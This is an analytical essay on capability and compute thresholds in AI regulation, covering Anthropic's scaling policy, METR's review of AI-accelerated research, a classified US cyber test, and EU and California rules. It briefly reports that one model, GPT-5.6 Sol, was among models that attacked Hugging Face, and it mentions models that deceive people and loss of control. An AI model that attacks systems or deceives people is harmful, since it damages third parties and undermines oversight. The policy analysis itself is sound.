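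Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before the release and changed which threats ASL-3 security had to withstand. According to the revision history, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may well have been sensible. But a company that writes both the trigger and the safeguards can change the safeguards when it sees that it is about to meet the trigger.

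Classifying a model as over a threshold also didn't guarantee that all the required safeguards were in place. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in that report that its classifiers, part of the protection the trigger was supposed to bring, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. As a result, it raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

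By autumn 2026 the lower threshold was no longer hard to apply. In September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it, which took little extra effort because the company already had the safeguards in place. The higher threshold was harder. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, six months after revising the threshold's wording to match more closely the threat it was worried about.

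If a developer wrongly concludes that a model has crossed the higher threshold, the wider safeguards could block a good deal of legitimate biology. That risk is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it also gives the developer a commercial reason to find the evidence insufficient. An outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell which reason led to it.

### What happened in a real laboratory

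The volunteers who scored 63% with Opus 4 wrote plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models also help beginners do the laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet without AI tools.

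Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models had no safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

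The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

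Few people finished in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. This is good evidence against a huge effect on the average beginner, but a moderate effect remains plausible.

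Although the trial included Opus 4, its results don't establish that Anthropic's precaution was a false alarm. Anthropic would want to know about the most capable people who might misuse a model, and an average over 77 volunteers is weak evidence about them. On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder than the trial, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks.

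The result shows even less about the models of late 2026. GPT-5 became available on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week, so participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old. Better models should make some of the errors that hindered participants, such as wrong DNA sequences, less often, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that already reduce them. Other obstacles, such as having to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, may last longer. A new trial would help, but this one took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results came out six months after it ended. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would either release very slowly or rely on results for an older model.

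The trial's more lasting finding for thresholds is probably the gap between test scores and practical help. When the trial took place, models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, yet they gave beginners at most modest help. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which beginners often can't do. If so, written tests overstate how much a model helps amateurs, who are the concern of the lower threshold. The tests may be a better guide to the higher threshold, which concerns teams of trained scientists.

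### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for models that could speed up research enough to be dangerous. For now the company applies it only to AI research. A model can reach it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires three things:

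- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in the quickest sustained period before AI was helping much.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would usually not achieve that, because they also need chips for their experiments.

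Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to show its models are below this threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. In May METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR said that the survey sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown people answer such questions unreliably. By August Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the threshold.

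METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called their early warning threshold. It also thought that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

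The newsletter thezvi quotes METR's main findings. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Combining this with other evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The podcast host Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

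If these figures are right, the acceleration test is very close to being met. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, but the interval extends further above 2 than below it, so there is a roughly even chance that the true figure is at least 2. The other two requirements look easier to satisfy. The policy requires only that it be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

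One could reasonably disagree. The index covers well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which research to pursue, may be slower. METR also thought that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

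In its public reply, Anthropic did not say whether the threshold had been met. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. As ETV Bharat reported, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

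The threshold is met only when Anthropic determines that it is, so METR's opinion doesn't trigger anything by itself. Once Anthropic makes that determination, its plans include completing ambitious security projects, keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development, and having at least one outside expert review its risk reports. Anthropic had already begun some of this work. If METR is right about July, though, the company had been past the threshold for several months without saying so, and a warning given after the threshold is crossed is of limited use when capabilities are improving this fast.

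### A classified benchmark

The US government has also chosen a capability threshold for hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The test results determine which models are "covered frontier models". This category is separate from the one the state laws define by 10^26 operations, despite the similar names.

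Several departments, including the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, jointly design the test. The National Security Agency (NSA) designates the models, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. A developer can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and the government can help choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early, presumably so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

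The scheme is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as significant institutional machinery, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Both firms are probably right to take it seriously, because an agency with a working test and a list of covered models could much more easily make the scheme compulsory later.

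The public can read in the order how the process works, but cannot see the benchmark or the score that makes a model covered. There seems to be no formal appeal against a designation. For now, a developer that disagrees can decline to take part, which is a better remedy than most appeals. If the scheme became compulsory, the lack of an appeal would matter a great deal, and adding one would be awkward because the developer might have to argue that the NSA had misjudged its model without seeing the test.

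Secrecy does have advantages. A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, so the scores should stay meaningful for longer. It also can't aim to score just below a pass mark it doesn't know, whereas Nvidia could design chips to fall just below the published limits. A public list of the hacking skills that most worry the NSA would also help attackers.

Keeping the test secret sacrifices the predictability that makes rules attractive. A developer can measure its own compute, but it learns its score on a secret test only by showing the government a model it has already trained. Outside researchers can't check whether the benchmark measures hacking well, or whether the NSA applies the same pass mark to every company. The test also misses any model that developers don't submit, so its recall depends on which developers volunteer, and careless ones seem least likely to.

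The government could reduce some of these problems without revealing the test. It could publish how many models it has tested and designated, describe the kinds of skill the benchmark covers, and let reviewers with security clearance report whether the scores predict success in realistic attacks.

Officials who use a threshold, even a secret one, at least have to apply the same test to the next model. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 did not rest on any published category. The two models' capabilities may have justified the restrictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that attacked Hugging Face. But other developers could not tell from the restrictions which capabilities would bring the same treatment or what they would have to change to avoid it.

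## Exceptions, designation and revision of the line

Any trigger will misclassify some cases. A law can let a company argue that its case was wrongly included, let an authority designate a case that the trigger missed, or allow the trigger to be revised. A successful argument or a designation affects one company, while a revised trigger affects all of them.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a good example of how such corrections work, because the European Commission has been making them since 2023. The Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose online services other businesses need to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's and must let users take their data elsewhere.

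### How the Digital Markets Act corrects its numbers

The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets three requirements for a gatekeeper. The company must have a significant impact on the EU market, its service must be an important gateway between businesses and customers, and its position must be entrenched and durable. None of these is easy to measure, so the Act presumes them from numbers:

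- For impact, EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service on offer in at least three EU countries.
- For the gateway, at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- For durability, those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

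A company that meets all of these thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the company has six more months to comply. The company can argue in its notification that its service is an exception. The Commission can reject a weak argument at once, but if the argument "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, it can open an investigation. It can also investigate and designate a service that doesn't meet all the thresholds.

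| Service | Route | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rebuttal | 2 months | Designated |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Rebuttal, then investigation | 7 months | Not designated |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Rebuttal | 10 weeks | Not designated |
| iPadOS | Designation below the numbers | Nearly 8 months | Designated |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | Designation below the numbers | Over 12 months so far | Undecided in early December 2026 |
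| Facebook Marketplace | Request for removal | Over 13 months | Removed |

The Act describes a successful rebuttal as exceptional, but 12 of the 15 that companies had filed by April 2026 succeeded. The European Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Four of the investigations concerned Apple and Microsoft, and the fifth concerned the social network X. None of the investigations led to a designation.

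Of the 35 services that met the numerical test, the Commission designated 23, including one it later released, and decided that the other 12 were not gateways. If the Commission's decisions were correct, the test's precision was roughly 66%. Without rebuttals, about a third of the services covered by the Act would have been included by mistake.

The reasons for the exceptions show where the proxy fails. Gmail and Outlook.com met the thresholds, but email runs on open standards. A business can write to a Gmail user from any email service, so Google doesn't control access to that user. Apple Maps and Apple Ads also met the thresholds, but heise online's *Too insignificant* reports that the Commission found comparatively low use of Apple Maps and a limited scale for Apple Ads. A user count doesn't show this, because a service can have 45 million users and still matter little to businesses if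 a rival has several times as many.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services* records the February 2024 decisions on the four Apple and Microsoft services. Two of them, the search engine Bing and the browser Edge, had far fewer users than Google's equivalents. Opera, which makes a competing browser, went to court over the decision to leave out Edge, and the case was still pending in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Rivals can therefore challenge an exception that an authority grants too easily, but the process is slow.

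### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has tested the rebuttal process hardest. Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* explains that it was the only gatekeeper to fall below the €7.5 billion turnover threshold and qualified through its worldwide market value instead. ByteDance argued that this value came mostly from China, that many TikTok users also used other social networks, and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google rather than an entrenched power.

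The EU's General Court rejected all of this in July 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the judgment, the court held that ByteDance's high market value and large EU audience together reflected its ability to make money from those users. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but said it had since grown to half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, even though Meta and Google had launched imitations. The court also found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but held that they made no difference.

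The judgment limits what a company can argue. ByteDance could use any evidence, numerical or not, that related directly to the numerical thresholds, but the Commission was right to ignore arguments about the Act's general policy aims. This limit seems sensible, because the thresholds would not save any work if every company near them could reargue the law's purpose.

The EU's highest court heard ByteDance's appeal on 12 May 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* (2026). In October an adviser to the court recommended dismissing the appeal. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* adds that the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases and should rule in the coming months. By then the dispute will have lasted more than three years. ByteDance's duties under the regime have nevertheless applied since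 March 2024, because the General Court refused to suspend them while it considered the case.

### Adding services that the numbers missed

Apple's tablet software, iPadOS, had eleven times as many business users as the threshold requires but slightly too few ordinary users, RTÉ reported. The Commission expected the number of ordinary users to rise and found that both groups would have trouble leaving. It opened its investigation on 5 September 2023 and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, well within the 12 months that Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives as the target for such investigations.

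Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU, yet neither meets the thresholds, presumably because a test based on millions of monthly users suits consumer apps better than services that companies buy. In June 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that both should be gatekeepers. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* lists the Commission's reasons, including high switching costs, investment far ahead of competitors', and AI tools that had become a "decisive factor" when customers chose a cloud provider.

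On 30 November a final decision was still weeks away, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, so it would miss the 12-month target. Microsoft has complained that regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud, which has 14% of the world market against Azure's 21%. Such complaints are hard to avoid when an authority picks cases by name, whereas under a numerical test Microsoft could at least see what separated it from Google.

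If the Commission confirms both designations, the numerical test will have caught 23 of 26 known gateways, or 88%. The true share could be lower, because the Commission discovers a missed service only by investigating it. A company that thinks the test has wrongly caught it will object and supply evidence, but a company the test has missed has an incentive to keep quiet. That probably explains why the Commission has dealt with 15 rebuttals but opened only three investigations into services below the thresholds.

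The Commission released Facebook Marketplace from the regime in April 2025, after Meta removed business users from the service and so took it below the threshold of 10,000 in 2024. Meta's move resembles the behaviour of firms that stay just under a threshold, but here it seems harmless, because a marketplace with hardly any businesses on it is no longer much of a gateway for them.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Digital Markets Act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. The Commission was reviewing its own work, and some respondents to its consultation disagreed. One criticism is that a service must exceed the user thresholds for three years. An AI service that first passed 45 million users in 2024 could not meet the test until the end of 2026. The Commission can act sooner against a company that is likely to become entrenched,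 imposing only some of the duties, but it has never done so.

### The AI Act's version

The AI Act uses a similar design for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 52, a provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no such risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that, to succeed, the provider has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

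The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. One criterion is a high impact on the EU market, which is presumed once a model has 10,000 registered business users, the same figure as in the DMA. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but can't demand them itself.

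| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company must notify | Within two months | Within two weeks |
| Decision on a rebuttal | 45 working days, longer with an investigation | No deadline |
| Designation without the numbers | 12-month target | No deadline |
| Duties begin | Six months after designation | No grace period for new models |
| Company can ask for reconsideration | At any time | From six months after designation |

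As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a successful rebuttal, a designation or an alert under the AI Act. One reason may be that the Commission could not enforce these rules until August. Another may be that a company filing a rebuttal has to argue that its model is worse than its competitors', which makes the model harder to sell.

Rebuttals may become more common as ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP. Companies contested designation for 15 of the 35 services that met the DMA's numerical thresholds, or 43%. If providers contested the same share of the roughly 37 models a year that Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies, the Commission would receive about 16 rebuttals a year, compared with 15 in nearly three years under the DMA. Each rebuttal under the AI Act would require a technical judgement about a model's capabilities, and the Act gives the Commission no deadline.

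The standard for rebuttal also becomes easier to meet over time. A model as capable as today's best will be behind the most advanced models in 2028, so its developer could ask to have it removed from the regime even though it would be just as able to help with a cyberattack. This is consistent with the Act's relative definition of systemic risk, but it is a poor result for anyone who wanted the Act to cover a fixed level of danger.

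Designation is the natural remedy for a capable model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, but speed is likely to be the difficulty. The iPadOS investigation took nearly eight months, which is reasonable for an operating system that people will use for years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An investigation that long into a single model could end after its developer had replaced it, and designation under the Act applies to the model rather than the developer.

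### The list of high-risk uses

Another part of the AI Act uses a list instead of a number. Annex III names uses of AI that count as high-risk in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing, border control and access to essential services such as credit. Providers of these systems have duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Such a list can easily catch trivial tools along with important ones. For example, a program that ranks job applicants and one that only puts their CVs into a standard format both help an employer hire people.

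Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report.
- It looks for departures from earlier decisions, as when software checks whether a teacher has marked one pupil unusually harshly, and doesn't replace human review.
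- It only prepares for a decision, for example by translating the documents.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as someone's performance at work or likely behaviour.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, and the Act as adopted in 2024 also required it to enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the assessment later and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. This is a weaker check than the one in the DMA, where a company that meets the numerical thresholds remains covered unless the Commission agrees to exempt it. But there are far more AI products than very large online platforms, and no regulator could approve every exemption in advance.

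The list was difficult to apply even before it had this exemption. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI tried to use drafts of the Act to classify 106 AI systems that companies use in departments such as marketing, production and human resources. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide on the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

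The sample wasn't random, so these shares may not hold for AI products in general. The number of unclear cases is more informative, because the people who classified the systems knew the draft law well. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. A small company without lawyers would presumably have been unsure about more systems.

The final exemption should settle some of these cases, such as simple sorting tools, but it raises new questions. Suppose a program summarises each job application before a manager reads it. The provider could call this preparation, but a manager with 300 applications may read only the summaries, which would give the program a large influence on who gets an interview. If the summary also rates the applicant's suitability, the program is probably profiling people and so can't use the exemption.

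The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, but the Commission missed that date. Lawmakers later postponed the high-risk duties, but a company designing a product in early 2026 still had to guess whether it would count as high-risk. Examples will help most with common products and much less with new kinds of tools, for which a provider's own judgement is also hardest to check.

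### Ways to move the line

Correcting individual cases works well if the trigger misclassifies few models. If it misses a growing share of the models it is meant to cover, as the 10^26 threshold seems to, somebody has to revise the trigger itself.

The most predictable method is to write the changes into the law in advance. The US merger notification threshold has risen with national income since 2005. Nobody has to propose each increase, companies can see it coming, and lobbyists have no yearly decision to influence. This works because the government already publishes national income figures.

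Adjusting a compute threshold automatically would require an official index of how fast training methods improve, and none exists. A legislature could fix a rate instead, but errors in the rate would compound quickly. Suppose a law divided a threshold of 10^26 by six every year. After three years it would be 4.6 × 10^23. If efficiency had improved threefold a year, that would be eight times lower than needed to cover the same capability. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would be almost five times too high. Linking the threshold to the largest training run would avoid guessing the rate, but could raise the threshold when efficiency gains call for lowering it.

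A legislature can instead let an authority choose the new number. Article 51 of the AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold by a "delegated act", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

EU treaties let legislators delegate to the Commission only changes to the "non-essential elements" of a law. The AI Act's compute threshold probably qualifies, because legislators defined systemic risk in words and used the threshold only as evidence of it. The DMA delegates less. The Commission can change how companies count their users, but only legislators can change the 45 million threshold.

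American law also lets legislatures delegate a good deal to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a lenient test that the Supreme Court applied again in 2025 when it upheld a telephone and internet subsidy program. California's courts likewise accept delegation if the legislature settles the basic policy and gives adequate guidance. Legal limits are therefore unlikely to be the main reason American AI laws leave their thresholds to legislators.

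Delegation also doesn't guarantee quick revision. The Commission has had the power to change the compute threshold since 2024, and experts and governments have pressed it to act, but it has left the threshold at 10^25. The US drug agency uses its emergency powers much more readily, perhaps because deaths from a new drug create pressure to act that a slowly ageing threshold does not.

Whoever decides will face lobbying. The head of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to raise the bank threshold, and Congress later did. Agencies face similar pressure, possibly with less public attention, since few people follow amendments to a technical definition. But unlike legislatures, agencies usually have to publish their reasons and defend them in court.

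### California's annual review

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

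In place of that power, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature does not have to act on it.

Under the amendment, only the legislature can change the definition that determines which companies SB 53 covers. There were two reasonable objections to the attorney general's original power to do so. The same elected official would have decided which companies the law covered and sued them for breaking it, and a developer planning a training run would have had to worry that the definition might change before the run ended. The legislature could have dealt with both problems through a narrower change, by giving the power to the Department of Technology and applying any new definition only to later training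 runs.

The review clause clarifies which models the rule is meant to cover. According to the California Department of Technology, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". By that standard, Anthropic's figures are direct evidence that the threshold needs to change.

The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favour counting operations over testing capabilities, so the department seems more likely to recommend lowering the compute threshold than replacing it. The clause also directs the department to follow any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, also uses 10^26, so its passage unchanged could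 discourage California from choosing a lower number.

The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures. It can still consider the figures because it must assess recent evidence, but other developers and independent researchers could not comment on them for the first report.

Even if the legislature responded promptly to the report with an ordinary bill in early 2027, the threshold would not change until January 2028, because most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that suited a given capability when the report arrived will be six times too high by then. An urgent bill could take effect at once but would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

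New York and Illinois would then have to decide separately whether to follow. They copied California's definition partly to give companies one test to apply, and a legislature that changes the definition before the others do gives up some of that uniformity. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would rather have Congress tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would put one expert body in charge of the definition, but it would also make coverage depend on capability tests, which are hard to run and whose results are hard to agree on.

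The Center for Data Innovation worries mostly that the threshold will cover too many models, and cites a projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite problem, covering too few. In either case, a legislature that leaves the threshold unchanged is also choosing whom the law covers. Opponents of a change to SB 53's threshold can block it by preventing a vote, whereas once the Commission has adopted a new threshold under the AI Act, opponents must win a vote to stop it.

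## Choosing a trigger for AI rules, with a worked comparison

Anyone writing a trigger for an AI rule has to decide which models the rule is for; whether it attaches to models, developers or uses; which proxy to use; where to set the threshold; and how heavy the duties should be. It helps to decide in this order because each choice limits the next. Public arguments tend to start with the threshold, but people can't settle whether it should be 10^25 or 10^26 until they agree on what the rule is for.

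### Which models the rule is for

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, people in industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category. But the names they use for this category, such as "dual-use foundation models" and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", don't mean the same thing.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals that differ a good deal in precision. Anthropic (2026) names four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law addresses similar topics. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", a term OpenAI never defines.

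One easy remedy would be for a bill's sponsors to go through 20 existing models and state which ones they would want covered, and why. The reasons would stay useful longer than the list, which would soon be out of date, and anyone could use them to count a proposed trigger's errors.

The sponsors should also decide whether they mainly want to prevent harm or to learn about it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. If such a law covers a harmless model, officials at least learn something about models of that kind. Blocking the release of a harmless model does far more damage and teaches them little.

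### Models, developers or uses

Rules about how AI is used work well for harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring. They work much less well for dangers that arise in training, because a company that buys access to a model usually can't tell whether the model tends to deceive people, and couldn't fix the problem even if it knew.

Such rules can also apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs and services. It defined a "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed both a plan and an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advert.

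Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate frontier AI companies. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which US law regulates largely as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely changes that way after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

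Some dangers from AI don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them is near a compute threshold. A rule about models also has to specify when an altered model counts as a new one. A rule about companies can avoid that question by requiring a developer to report regularly on any major new capability it has found in any of its models.

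A spending test also has definitional problems. Somebody must decide whether the $1 billion includes chip design or the salaries of product staff, much as Westover and Sheffield had to decide what counts as "capabilities activities". These problems matter less than they do for compute, because a company that spends $10 billion exceeds the threshold on any reasonable definition. A developer could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

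A legislature can also let one model trigger duties for the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, which they consider a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already works partly this way, but it misses developers whose models all stay below the threshold.

### Choosing a proxy

A proxy is useful only if the developer knows its value in time to do what the rule requires. Bommasani and colleagues call this "determination time". They point out that a rule can't easily make a developer handle its training data carefully if the developer finds out that it is covered only after releasing the model. The main candidates become known at different stages:

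| Quantity | When the developer knows it | Duties it suits |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending | When it sets its budget | Company-wide security and reporting |
| Training compute | Before training | Notification, precautions during training |
| Test results | After training | Conditions on release |
| Number of users | After release | Monitoring of incidents |

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. It adds that because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold exempts universities and small companies without needing a separate size test. That is true for now, but will become less reliable as training gets cheaper.

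On evasion, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This argument is fairly convincing for secret training runs, but it doesn't cover legal ways of lowering the compute count, such as training a small model from a large one.

Bommasani and colleagues also accept compute as a first filter but advise against using it alone. For safety rules, they find risk evaluations and evidence of a model's actual impact more promising, though they doubt that existing evaluations are trustworthy enough. They also recommend that officials be able to replace the metric itself. Changing the threshold would not help if compute stopped tracking danger.

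The Center for Data Innovation wants the category defined by capability. The argument for this is that two equally dangerous models should face the same rules, however their developers made them. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) considers compute a workable proxy but wants definitions that focus on capability and change over time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Capabilities are also hardest to assess during training, when some precautions may need to start. These objections are strong against a trigger that relies on whatever a developer happens to discover, but weaker if every developer above a compute threshold has to run the same tests. This is a good argument for using compute and capability together.

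Anthropic's proposal combines compute with company size. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic thinks adding a capability threshold later may make sense.

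The spending test would cover a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its heavier duties. The revenue test is more lenient than the cutoff of about $100 million that Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had earlier given as an example of a possible cutoff.

### A small firm with a powerful open model

These approaches differ most over small firms. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year and spends $250 million. It uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that is extremely good at hacking, then publishes the weights so that anyone can download and modify the model.

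| Approach | Is the firm covered? |
|---|---|
| US state laws, 10^26 | No |
| Compute as a first filter, at 10^25 | Yes, before training |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, $1 billion in spending | No |
| Anthropic, 10^25 plus company size | No, because it is too small |
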